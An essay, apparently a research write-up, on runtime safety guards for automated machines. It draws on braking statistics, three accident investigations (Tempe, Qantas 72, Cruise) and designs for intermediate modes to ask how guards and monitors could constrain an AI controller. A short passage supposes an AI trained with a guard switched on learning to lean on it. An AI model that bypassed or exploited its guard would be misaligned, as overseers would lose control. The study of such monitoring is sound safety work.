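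Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55% for crashes with at least a moderate injury. The systems have also improved. An earlier analysis of the same vehicles, which MITRE (2025) summarises, found that the reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

Braking for pedestrians and cyclists helped much less. It prevented 8.5% of injury crashes in which a single car hit one of them head-on. The estimate for fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few of these crashes for that figure to be reliable.

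The researchers mainly used quasi-induced exposure to account for how much each group of cars was exposed to danger. This method compares the crashes a system should prevent with control crashes it should not affect. If cars without emergency braking have 100 relevant crashes per 100 control crashes, and cars with it have 51 per 100, the estimated reduction is 49%.

The method gives a wrong estimate if the system changes the number of control crashes. Suppose the controls are crashes in which another car hits this one from behind, and needless braking makes them 10% more common. A true reduction of 45% would then be estimated as 50%. Mileage would be a more direct measure of exposure, and a separate study by MITRE (2025), the organisation that runs PARTS, explored using it.

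The data also don't show how much of the benefit came from automatic braking. Every car with emergency braking in the study also had a forward collision warning, so some drivers probably braked in time because of the warning. The researchers knew only whether a car was built with the system, not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash. If many drivers had switched it off, the estimate understates how many crashes the system prevents when it is on.

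Results from lane-keeping systems hint that only warning the driver may help less than also steering the car. Cars that only warned the driver about leaving the lane did not run off the road significantly less often, while cars that could also steer back ran off the road 5% less often. But a driver drifting off the road may be asleep, and a warning may work better on a driver who has only looked away from the traffic ahead.

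An average over many crashes can also hide the situations in which a guard rarely works. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, November 2026) reported on American Automobile Association tests of automatic emergency braking in four new car models. All four avoided a collision in the standard intersection tests, an improvement on the association's earlier results, but three failed when another car turned into their path.

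### The US braking rule

Almost all new cars in the United States now have emergency braking, although no federal standard yet requires it. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target. (IIHS is a research institute funded by insurers.) The promise set a low standard, as a comparison with the planned federal rule, FMVSS 127, shows:

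| | Voluntary commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid a collision in daylight and in darkness |
| Highest speed at which the system must activate | Not specified | 90 mph |
| Deadline for large carmakers | Met in 2026 | September 2029, with a proposed delay to September 2031 |

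A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the vehicle ahead satisfies the commitment. Many current systems do much better, but the rule is still a large step. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. The system must therefore recognise a stopped car from at least six times as far away, where it is harder to tell whether the car is in the same lane and false alarms are more likely.

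NHTSA issued the automatic emergency braking rule in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect and in what form. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying it by two years. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had not consistently avoided contact at high speed or in low light.

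Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposes the delay. It calls the extra time unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group finds it odd that the government is meanwhile speeding up deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

Neither side has good figures on false braking, so nobody can say how many needless stops come with the 49% reduction. The rule includes a test for false activation, but a test track has few of the shadows, bridges and parked cars that a system encounters on the road. Crash records don't help much because a car that brakes needlessly without crashing leaves no police report. NHTSA has asked the public for data on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

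### What carries over to AI

Halving rear-end crashes is a great success for emergency braking in cars driven by people, but it would be a weak guarantee for an AI. If an AI made one dangerous proposal every 10,000 hours, a guard that stopped half of them would allow a crash every 20,000 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because emergency braking is designed to act late, leaving most situations to the driver. A guard around an AI could brake earlier, but it would interrupt more often.

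The F-16's Auto GCAS looks closer to what an AI would need, but some of its success depends on having a pilot on board. It can safely disengage when the navigation system fails because a conscious pilot can look out of the window. An AI that uses the same navigation data might fail at the same time. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, but an AI could not safely have that right because the proofs require that it cannot bypass the guard. A human supervisor would have to control any off switch.

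Even the 1.5-second limit came from measuring when pilots felt that they had to pull up. An AI feels no such discomfort, so it might routinely plan to turn away half a second before the last chance to avoid a crash. A guard set for human pilots would then interrupt many manoeuvres that would have ended safely. Engineers would have to measure the limit again for each AI, and perhaps after each update.

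People also change their behaviour once they have a guard. Hobbs and Li write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and trust it too much. If drivers with emergency braking follow other cars more closely, the measured reduction in rear-end crashes already includes that effect, but it leaves out other kinds of crash, such as when a driver feels safe enough to read a message and runs off the road.

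An AI could change in a similar way if developers train it with the guard switched on. If training rewards speed and the guard prevents every crash, the AI has little reason to learn to brake early. It may then rely on the guard in ordinary traffic, so that the guard has to intervene on every trip rather than only in rare emergencies. Developers can discourage this by penalising the AI for each intervention, but a service record from one version of the AI would still be weak evidence of how often the next version will need its guard.

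## What accident investigations show

Service records count how often a guard worked but rarely explain why one failed. Accident investigators take a single failure and reconstruct it, sometimes to the hundredth of a second. Three investigations and a collection of smaller incidents show guarded systems failing in four ways:

| Failure | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Danger is imminent and the guard does nothing | The Volvo's own emergency braking, Tempe, 2018 |
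| Late intervention | The guard acts too late to prevent the accident | Uber's emergency logic, Tempe, 2018; Cruise's braking before impact, San Francisco, 2023 |
| Wrong intervention | The guard acts although there is no danger | Qantas Flight 72, 2008 |
| Harmful fallback | A response is justified, but the fallback itself does harm | Cruise's pull-over after impact, San Francisco, 2023; robotaxis blocking ambulances |

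A guard may fail to intervene because it misses a hazard, or intervene wrongly because of a false alarm. It may also detect a real problem, but people still get hurt because it intervenes too late or its fallback is harmful. None of the machines in these accidents had a textbook Simplex design, but all had automatic functions that acted as guards.

### Tempe: one guard switched off, another delayed

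On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the system's recorded data to work out how it had classified her:

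| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
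| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

When the software first detected the woman, the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, roughly four times its stopping distance. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's design did not allow for.

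The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed its braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In such cases the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

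If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If it was too late, the car would only sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The backup operator got no useful warning either, because the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

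Besides imposing the one-second delay, the software limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared took 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. By the same estimate, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph with the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which let braking build up four times as fast.

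The Volvo also had a second guard, its own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera that could detect pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems ordered braking.

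Volvo later simulated what its braking system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17, usually because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car's speed was at the top of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. The simulated drop of more than 30 mph also exceeds 28 mph, the NTSB's figure for the most the system could slow a car for a pedestrian.

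The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what Uber had changed by the time it resumed testing nine months later. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking command takes priority, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 before the crash.

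### Qantas Flight 72: preventing a stall that was not happening

Uber had delayed its guard for fear of false alarms, and an aircraft accident ten years earlier shows how much harm a false alarm can do. Human pilots were in command, and the flight-control software was conventional, with no AI.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth. A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. When the measured angle is too high, the A330's computers push the nose down, whatever the pilots are doing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains that one of the three units that supply this measurement began sending brief false readings, some above 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2.

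The computers responded by pitching the aircraft down, which threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The designers had expected occasional false readings. The software normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and used unit 3 to check them. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the software kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, the software rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. But after the 1.2 seconds, it accepted the next readings without checking them.

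On Flight 72, a second false value happened to arrive at that moment. The software averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26. The stall protection then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees. At the same time, a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' commands had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

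The aircraft carried several flight-control computers in case one failed. After the first dive, the computer in charge found a disagreement between its two internal channels and handed over to the others. They applied the same rule to the same readings, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again. Extra computers do not protect against a flaw in a rule that all of them follow.

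Other design choices kept the accident from being worse. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds, and the software would have rejected a faulty unit before then. The other function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude.

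A delay to confirm a danger is therefore not a mistake in itself. Airbus used one close to the ground, where a wrong intervention would be deadliest, but Uber used one in every emergency, even when waiting a second would use up most of the time left.

The safety proofs require a guard that nobody can bypass, and the accident also shows the danger of one. An AI with correct readings from the two healthy units would have lost control of the aircraft's pitch, as the pilots did. The proofs assume that the guard has accurate data on the aircraft's state or on how wrong its measurements might be, and that assumption failed on Flight 72.

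### San Francisco: a fallback for a different collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath. A filing by Cruise (2024) includes a technical analysis the company commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm.

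The taxi first intervened a quarter of a second before impact, when it sent a braking command, and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her.

Koopman (2024) disagrees in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, citing a stopping calculation in Exponent's own report. The woman entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact, and Koopman writes that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. At the taxi's speed, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 4.2 metres to stop, which would have left about 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. A guard could react that fast only if it braked for any object in the lane without identifying it first.

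The worst failure came after the impact. Cruise's software chose its response partly by where it located the collision. This frontal collision should have led to an emergency stop, but the software treated it as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over into the outermost lane.

The software located the collision by looking up where it had last tracked the object. The woman was so close to the taxi that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors used for tracking. The sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision and chose to pull over.

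The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the taxi drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman.

A much simpler check stopped the taxi. It detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the taxi into a degraded mode. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check needed neither cameras nor lidar and did not identify the cause of the problem. It was also slow, stopping the taxi about seven seconds after it had begun to move.

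A backup is safe only in the situations engineers designed it for. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, but it is dangerous with a person under the wheels. In the crash, Cruise's software had a suitable fallback, the emergency stop, but failed to select it. A system with several backups therefore also has to recognise which situation it is in, which can be hard after a collision because whatever the car has hit may be too close for its sensors to detect.

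Exponent points out that the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when responding to a collision. The response was therefore affected by the software's error about the woman's position, but not by its failure to recognise her as a person, so better object recognition alone would not have solved the problem.

Koopman recommends that a car wait for a remote operator after any detected collision. Waiting would probably have prevented the dragging, because the taxi had correctly detected that it had hit something. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was moving.

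### When stopping is the hazard

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. Exponent's analysis does not confirm this, but the complaints were real. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected cases from news reports, public hearings and city records:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not clear the road.
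- During severe weather in Austin, Texas, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. Police had to move them.
- During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in the road and human drivers had to swerve around them.
- In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved it by hand.

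The robotaxis in these cases hit nobody, so every stop would count as a success under a safety rule that covered only collisions. The stops harmed people such a rule would not cover, such as patients waiting for an ambulance. Tandon and colleagues do not report how long the ambulance in Austin was delayed or whether the delay affected anyone's treatment.

Stopping is also less safe for a fleet than for a single car. One stationary car is usually a nuisance, but a storm or a power cut can stop many cars at once, just when ambulances and fire engines are busiest, and remote help can run short. Tandon and colleagues report that one company has about 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If 1,000 cars stopped together and each needed two minutes of an operator's attention, the last would wait almost half an hour.

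Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise police officers' gestures, follow spoken instructions and accept more guidance from remote operators. They cite a neural network that identified traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But researchers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and emergency scenes can be dark, smoky and crowded. Relying on such a network would also put machine learning into the fallback, which engineers usually try to keep simple.

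This advice seems to conflict with Koopman's, since one would have the car move out of the way and the other would keep it in place. A car could follow both by staying still after any contact until a person has checked around and under it, and by moving on request after other stops. To move on request, it would still need a reliable way to tell who is entitled to make the request.

The collection provides better evidence that stopping can cause harm than it does about why the cars stopped. Some of the stops may have been wrong interventions, made when there was no danger. The collection also includes a case in which a delivery robot blocked a fire engine and another in which police pulled over a car for driving without headlights. Tandon and colleagues attribute the harm in the Cruise crash to a sudden stop, but Exponent's data show that the dragging happened because the taxi moved again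 after stopping.

### Why accident reports give no failure rates

In all three accidents, the software that failed to protect people did what its designers had specified. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Uber's system logged no failures on its last trip. On Flight 72 a sensor unit malfunctioned, but the ATSB found the dives consistent with the flight-control software's normal logic. Bloomfield and Rushby use "system failures" for accidents that arise from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified.

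Such failures can recur whenever the same conditions do, so they have no steady rate like that of a part wearing out. Their frequency depends on how often a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk or a person lies hidden beside a bumper. Investigators reconstruct the conditions of one accident in detail but seldom measure how common those conditions are.

Investigators also choose cases because someone was hurt. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and nobody investigated the trips on which the software misclassified a pedestrian who then walked clear. Uber's records for the preceding 18 months list 37 other crashes and incidents, including 25 in which another vehicle hit a test car from behind. Needless braking by the test cars could have caused some of these rear-end crashes, but the NTSB's summary does not include how many followed a sudden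 stop.

The Qantas accident is unusual because investigators knew how much flying had taken place. It was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, a rate the ATSB judged to be within the limit that certification rules allow for an event this severe. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion.

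Even the count of robotaxi incidents is unreliable. Tandon and colleagues note that companies and public bodies report incidents differently and that no central system collects them. They describe their own cases as a small sample. Reports can also omit crucial facts. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two written reports to the US road-safety regulator, dated 3 and 11 October, did not mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, so a count of harmful fallbacks based on those reports would have missed this case.

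## How rare restricted AI participation is, and why

Few published guards use restricted participation, in which the AI stays in control with less authority. For example, a robotaxi that stops in the path of an ambulance might do less harm if its AI drove on at walking pace to the next side street. The judgement that such guards are rare rests on published architectures and the opinions of engineers who review them, not on a count of machines in service, so it reflects what designers propose more than what companies have built.

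The claim also needs narrowing. Limits that tighten because something has cast doubt on the AI, and lift when the doubt is resolved, are rare, but some other limits are common. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes two permanent limits: an AI that adjusts settings only within a range engineers have shown to be safe, and a robot that cannot leave an enclosed area. Other limits change with the surroundings, like those of the Pisa rover, which slowed down near obstacles.

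Adelard says that after a monitor detects a problem, the system should reach a safe state, hand over to another system, or do both. Its account does not include restricted AI participation. Adelard expects a person to take over in most cases, because engineers who could build a conventional controller for the job would not have needed the AI. In automated driving, the designs that an industry group judged most suitable had a doer, a checker and a fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, lists responses between continued autonomy and full shutdown as an open research problem.

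Remote assistance is the nearest thing to a counterexample on public roads. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator. In the versions that companies such as Zoox and Waymo have presented, the operator typically marks waypoints, while the car's own system still steers and brakes. The operator thus takes over part of the AI's authority over the route. But the car has to detect that it needs help, so remote assistance does not protect against errors that the car does not detect.

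### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Automotive engineers have a vocabulary for systems that keep working after something breaks, but they use it loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, cite 22 publications on automated vehicles that use these terms without defining them. They found no definitions in the main automotive safety standards either, so they proposed their own:

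| Term | What the system does after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Continues its function at normal performance or better | Steering with two motors, either of them strong enough alone |
| Fail-degraded | Continues its function at lower performance | An engine's "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish a trip slowly |
| Fail-safe | Ends its function and moves to a well-defined condition | A steering motor that goes slack so that the other can steer |
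| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | Steering that jams at speed |

A safe state here is one without unreasonable risk, and a system must maintain it to qualify for any of the first three labels. The label depends on the fault and on where engineers draw the system's boundary. For example, if one of two steering motors goes slack, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor is strong enough for normal driving, and fail-degraded if it is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving.

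Many authors also call a system fail-operational even if it keeps working only long enough to reach a safe stop. A "fail-operational" car may therefore be unable to continue its trip.

The vocabulary has a larger gap for AI because it starts from a fault, meaning an abnormal condition in a component. Stolte and colleagues assume that engineers have already accounted for the technology's limitations. A neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may have no fault in this sense. A car could be fail-degraded for every fault on its designers' list and still have no way to handle this error. Such limitations, rather than faults, caused most of the disengagements in the test drives that Hanselaar and colleagues cite.

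### An intermediate step in nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants have long had an intermediate system between normal operation and shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems. The control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant nears the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within that range without shutting it down. If safety parameters still cross their limits, the shutdown system starts a safe shutdown.

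Only the shutdown system has the level of assurance that nuclear safety requires. Engineers build the other two carefully, but the safety argument does not depend on them. The limitation system is useful because it makes shutdowns less frequent. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment. If the limitation system corrected nine out of ten excursions, for example, the plant would shut down once instead of ten times.

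All three systems use conventional software, so no AI stays in control at any stage. The plants are good evidence that an intermediate step can be useful but no evidence that an AI can be trusted during one. Bloomfield and Rushby's combination of an action guard and a backup guard would give cars a similar series of stages.

### A driving design with five modes

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) defines an unusually detailed set of intermediate modes for a car. The car has a main driving channel, which may include neural networks, and a backup channel with its own sensors and simpler algorithms.

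| Mode | Typical trigger | What controls the car |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No fault | The main channel |
| Detour | A fault in the backup channel | The main channel, which drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | A fault in the main channel, or conditions outside the operational design domain | The backup channel, which pulls over gently |
| Safe stop | A fault in the main network or the main channel's supervising controller | The backup channel, which cuts power to the main controller and then pulls over quickly or stops in the lane |
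| Emergency stop | A further fault during a detour or comfort stop | A basic controller, which brakes without using any sensors |

The AI keeps driving in only one of the four degraded modes, the detour, which the car enters when its backup has a fault. The AI is not under suspicion in this mode, and it drives with its full abilities to a different destination. If the car leaves the conditions its AI was designed for, it goes straight to a comfort stop under the backup's control. None of the design's five modes lets an AI under suspicion drive with less authority.

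The car is also less protected on the detour than in normal driving. The backup channel can no longer pull the car over, so if the main channel fails on the way to the repair shop, only blind braking is left.

Fu and colleagues checked the switching logic with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. The final model had over a billion states, and the check took several days on a powerful server. It confirmed, among other things, that exactly one working component always controls the car and that the system never reaches a state with no possible next step (a deadlock).

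An earlier version deadlocked. The backup's supervising controller had filled the main network with messages about a faulty sensor and then failed. The main controller tried to start a detour, but its command could not get onto the full network. The model checker took more than ten days to find this. The same model had passed every check when the network could hold one or two waiting messages instead of three. A design whose modes each work correctly can therefore still fail while switching between them, in circumstances that road tests would be unlikely to reproduce.

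The proof generously assumes that the system detects every fault, that every switch is instantaneous and successful, and that faults occur only in combinations that leave some mode available. The model also treats the car as safe as soon as a safe stop or emergency stop begins. For a neural network, detecting every fault is the hardest of these assumptions to meet.

### What the standards allow

In standards for automated driving, the fallback is to stop. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", as quoted by Brettin and colleagues. They also quote a legal definition in which the fallback manoeuvre ends with the vehicle stopped. Under these definitions, a car driving slowly towards the next exit has not reached a minimal risk condition.

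However, the J3016 definition concerns trips that cannot or should not continue, and it does not forbid a car from slowing down earlier. The standard does require an automated system to begin its fallback when it leaves its operational design domain, apart from brief exceptions such as sudden bad weather. Designers could work within this rule by including light fog in the domain at 30 kilometres an hour but not at 100. Slowing down in light fog would then keep the car inside its domain.

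The general guidance on AI in safety systems leaves more room. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers advice and sets no requirements. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, summarise the three architectures it suggests:

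- A conventional backup takes over when the AI's output is unsafe.
- A supervisor limits the AI to a safe subset of actions.
- Several AI components run in parallel, and the system combines their outputs or takes a vote.

Limiting an AI to a set of actions is close to restricted participation, although the limit could be permanent. Flehmig and colleagues' own design for ships taking on hydrogen fuel restricts the AI much further. Whether it is performing well or badly, the AI only forecasts how a leak will spread and advises the operators. An independent conventional system handles emergency shutdown.

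Flehmig and colleagues describe TS 22440, a successor to the technical report, as still under development. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on part 3, a set of application examples, on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC's proposed scope for part 2 includes conventional safety functions around AI, which could cover both stops and reduced modes.

European law also allows an AI to have partial authority. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including, where relevant, built-in constraints that the AI cannot override. A speed limit enforced by separate hardware would be one such constraint. In aviation, ASTM's standard accepts runtime assurance, a practice broad enough to include intermediate modes. The wording of the rules probably encourages car designers to plan for a stop, but it doesn't explain well why restricted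 modes are rare in other machines.

### Why two modes are usually enough for designers

One possible reason is that the proof of the switching theorem needs only two modes. A third mode may make the machine more useful, but it gives engineers more to verify. This is an inference from the mathematics, not a reason designers have given.

Most of the other explanations take a documented difficulty and infer that it deters designers. Hardware cost is partly an exception, because Fu and colleagues give it as a reason for their design. They rejected three full driving channels with a voter, an arrangement common in aerospace, as too expensive for cars.

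Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, calculated how a car's response to a broken sensor affects the equipment it needs. Their model car has 18 components, eight of them sensors. After a fault, it must retain 70% of its normal perception performance to keep driving in a degraded mode, but only 50% to make a controlled stop. They removed one sensor at a time and counted the additional cases in which the car could no longer meet its requirements in some direction. They found 292 such cases if the car had to keep driving and 73 if it only had to stop.

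Even with every sensor installed, the modeled car could not meet the requirements for continued driving in six cases. The worst case was judging the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. But Ferreira and Fallahi used hypothetical performance figures to demonstrate their method, so the fourfold difference was not measured on real cars. They also left out the cost of towing and idle vehicles, which would count against a policy of always stopping.

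#### A separate argument for each mode

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires each degraded mode to have its own explicit boundary, and warns against treating it as normal operation with lower performance. Suppose a car is allowed to keep driving at 30 kilometres an hour when rain impairs its camera. Its engineers have to show that the AI can drive safely at that speed with that impairment, which its record in dry weather does not establish. They also have to show that other traffic can cope with a slow car, and specify how much worse the rain may get before the car must stop. It is reasonable to guess that this work deters designers, but only the need for it is documented.

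The number of possible transitions between n modes is n(n − 1), so it also grows quickly, from 2 for two modes to 6 for three and 20 for five. Designers can leave most of these out. If a system may only move to more restrictive modes, five modes have at most ten transitions, and Fu and colleagues' safety requirements include six. The count therefore overstates the difficulty, and the deadlock they found is better evidence of it. Restoring authority to the AI adds transitions in the other direction, and each needs a rule for when the AI qualifies.

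#### Knowing which abilities still work

A guard only has to detect that something is wrong to order a stop, but if it is to restrict the AI sensibly, it also has to work out what the AI can still do. A driving AI with five separate abilities, such as finding lanes and predicting how pedestrians will move, can be in 32 possible conditions if each ability is either sound or impaired. A guard that misidentifies the condition may forbid lane changes when the problem is that the AI no longer detects cyclists.

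Strong evidence shows that this diagnosis is hard. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a system often needs learned vision to tell whether it is within its operational design domain, so errors in the vision also affect the check. Detectors of unfamiliar objects have a related weakness, because a network learns only the features its training task requires and may miss the one that makes a new object different. Adelard adds that an AI's confidence score usually depends on the AI itself, and warns engineers not to treat the score as a probability.

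If a monitor detected every problem but misidentified the failed ability one time in ten, one restriction in ten would leave the AI relying on the ability that had failed. A stop under the backup's control avoids this risk. Such misidentification is probably the most important explanation for learned systems, because better engineering of the modes does not remove it. Its connection to the rarity of restricted participation is still an inference.

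#### A restricted AI is still untrusted

An AI told to drive slowly may not do so, so a guard has to enforce the limit. Some restrictions are easy to enforce. A conventional limiter can cap a car's speed using a wheel sensor, and the cap reduces harm even if the AI detects nothing. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car has about a sixth of the energy it has at 72. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 4.3 metres to stop instead of 25. But it can still kill a pedestrian the AI fails to detect, so the original guard and backup have to stay in place.

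Other restrictions depend on what is happening in the scene. "Overtake only when the oncoming lane is clear" might be a useful rule for an AI under suspicion, but a guard cannot enforce it without reliable perception of its own. Designers can avoid this problem by forbidding overtaking altogether. However, according to Adelard, tighter limits are easier to monitor but give up some of the benefit of using AI. A reduced mode may therefore be either hard to enforce or not useful enough to be worthwhile.

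#### People and partial authority

Extra modes can confuse the people who supervise the machine. With five modes instead of two, an operator has to remember what the AI may do in each mode as well as whether it is in control. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that unclear shared control can leave each party expecting the other to act. Sharma and Pursiainen worry that a continuous stream of alerts will overwhelm operators when they have little time. These warnings are plausible, but they don't measure how many mistakes each additional mode would cause.

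### The case for more intermediate modes

A gentler response is worth using on weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a collision does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, and a stop always prevents the collision. Slowing down does a twentieth as much harm as a stop and prevents half of collisions. Stopping is then better than driving on if the chance of a collision is above one in 1,000, and slowing down is better than driving on if it is above one in 10,000. Stopping is better than slowing down only above about one in 530. Between one in 10,000 and one in 530, it is best to slow down, and a guard limited to permit-or-override control cannot do that.

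Slowing down can also resolve the doubt. In an example from the National Academies, a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object, and at night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is a plastic bag, the car has avoided an emergency stop.

The argument is stronger where stopping is dangerous. In earlier work, some of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, they judged this fallback unsafe. Stolte and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because a stopped car may still pose more risk than is acceptable. Stopping a robot may be more dangerous than stopping a car, because cutting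 its power while it is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person could cause the injury that the guard was meant to prevent.

A restricted AI would still need an assured backup. In the nuclear plants, engineers could add the limitation system without weakening the safety argument because the shutdown system remained in place as a backup. The same arrangement would suit an AI, with the restricted mode reducing the number of emergency stops and the backup guaranteeing safety. Engineers would then have to prove that the backup can still take over from every state the restricted mode allows, including a slow crawl through a junction, but not that the restricted AI is safe by itself.

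### Proposals for graded authority

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, describes how a robot's authority could vary during operation. Before the robot uses a skill, the system checks the robot's condition, the surroundings, the required permissions and whether a fallback is available. It can then allow the action, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to someone else. A skill that engineers validated in an empty workspace might run more slowly near a person, or not at all after a critical sensor fails.

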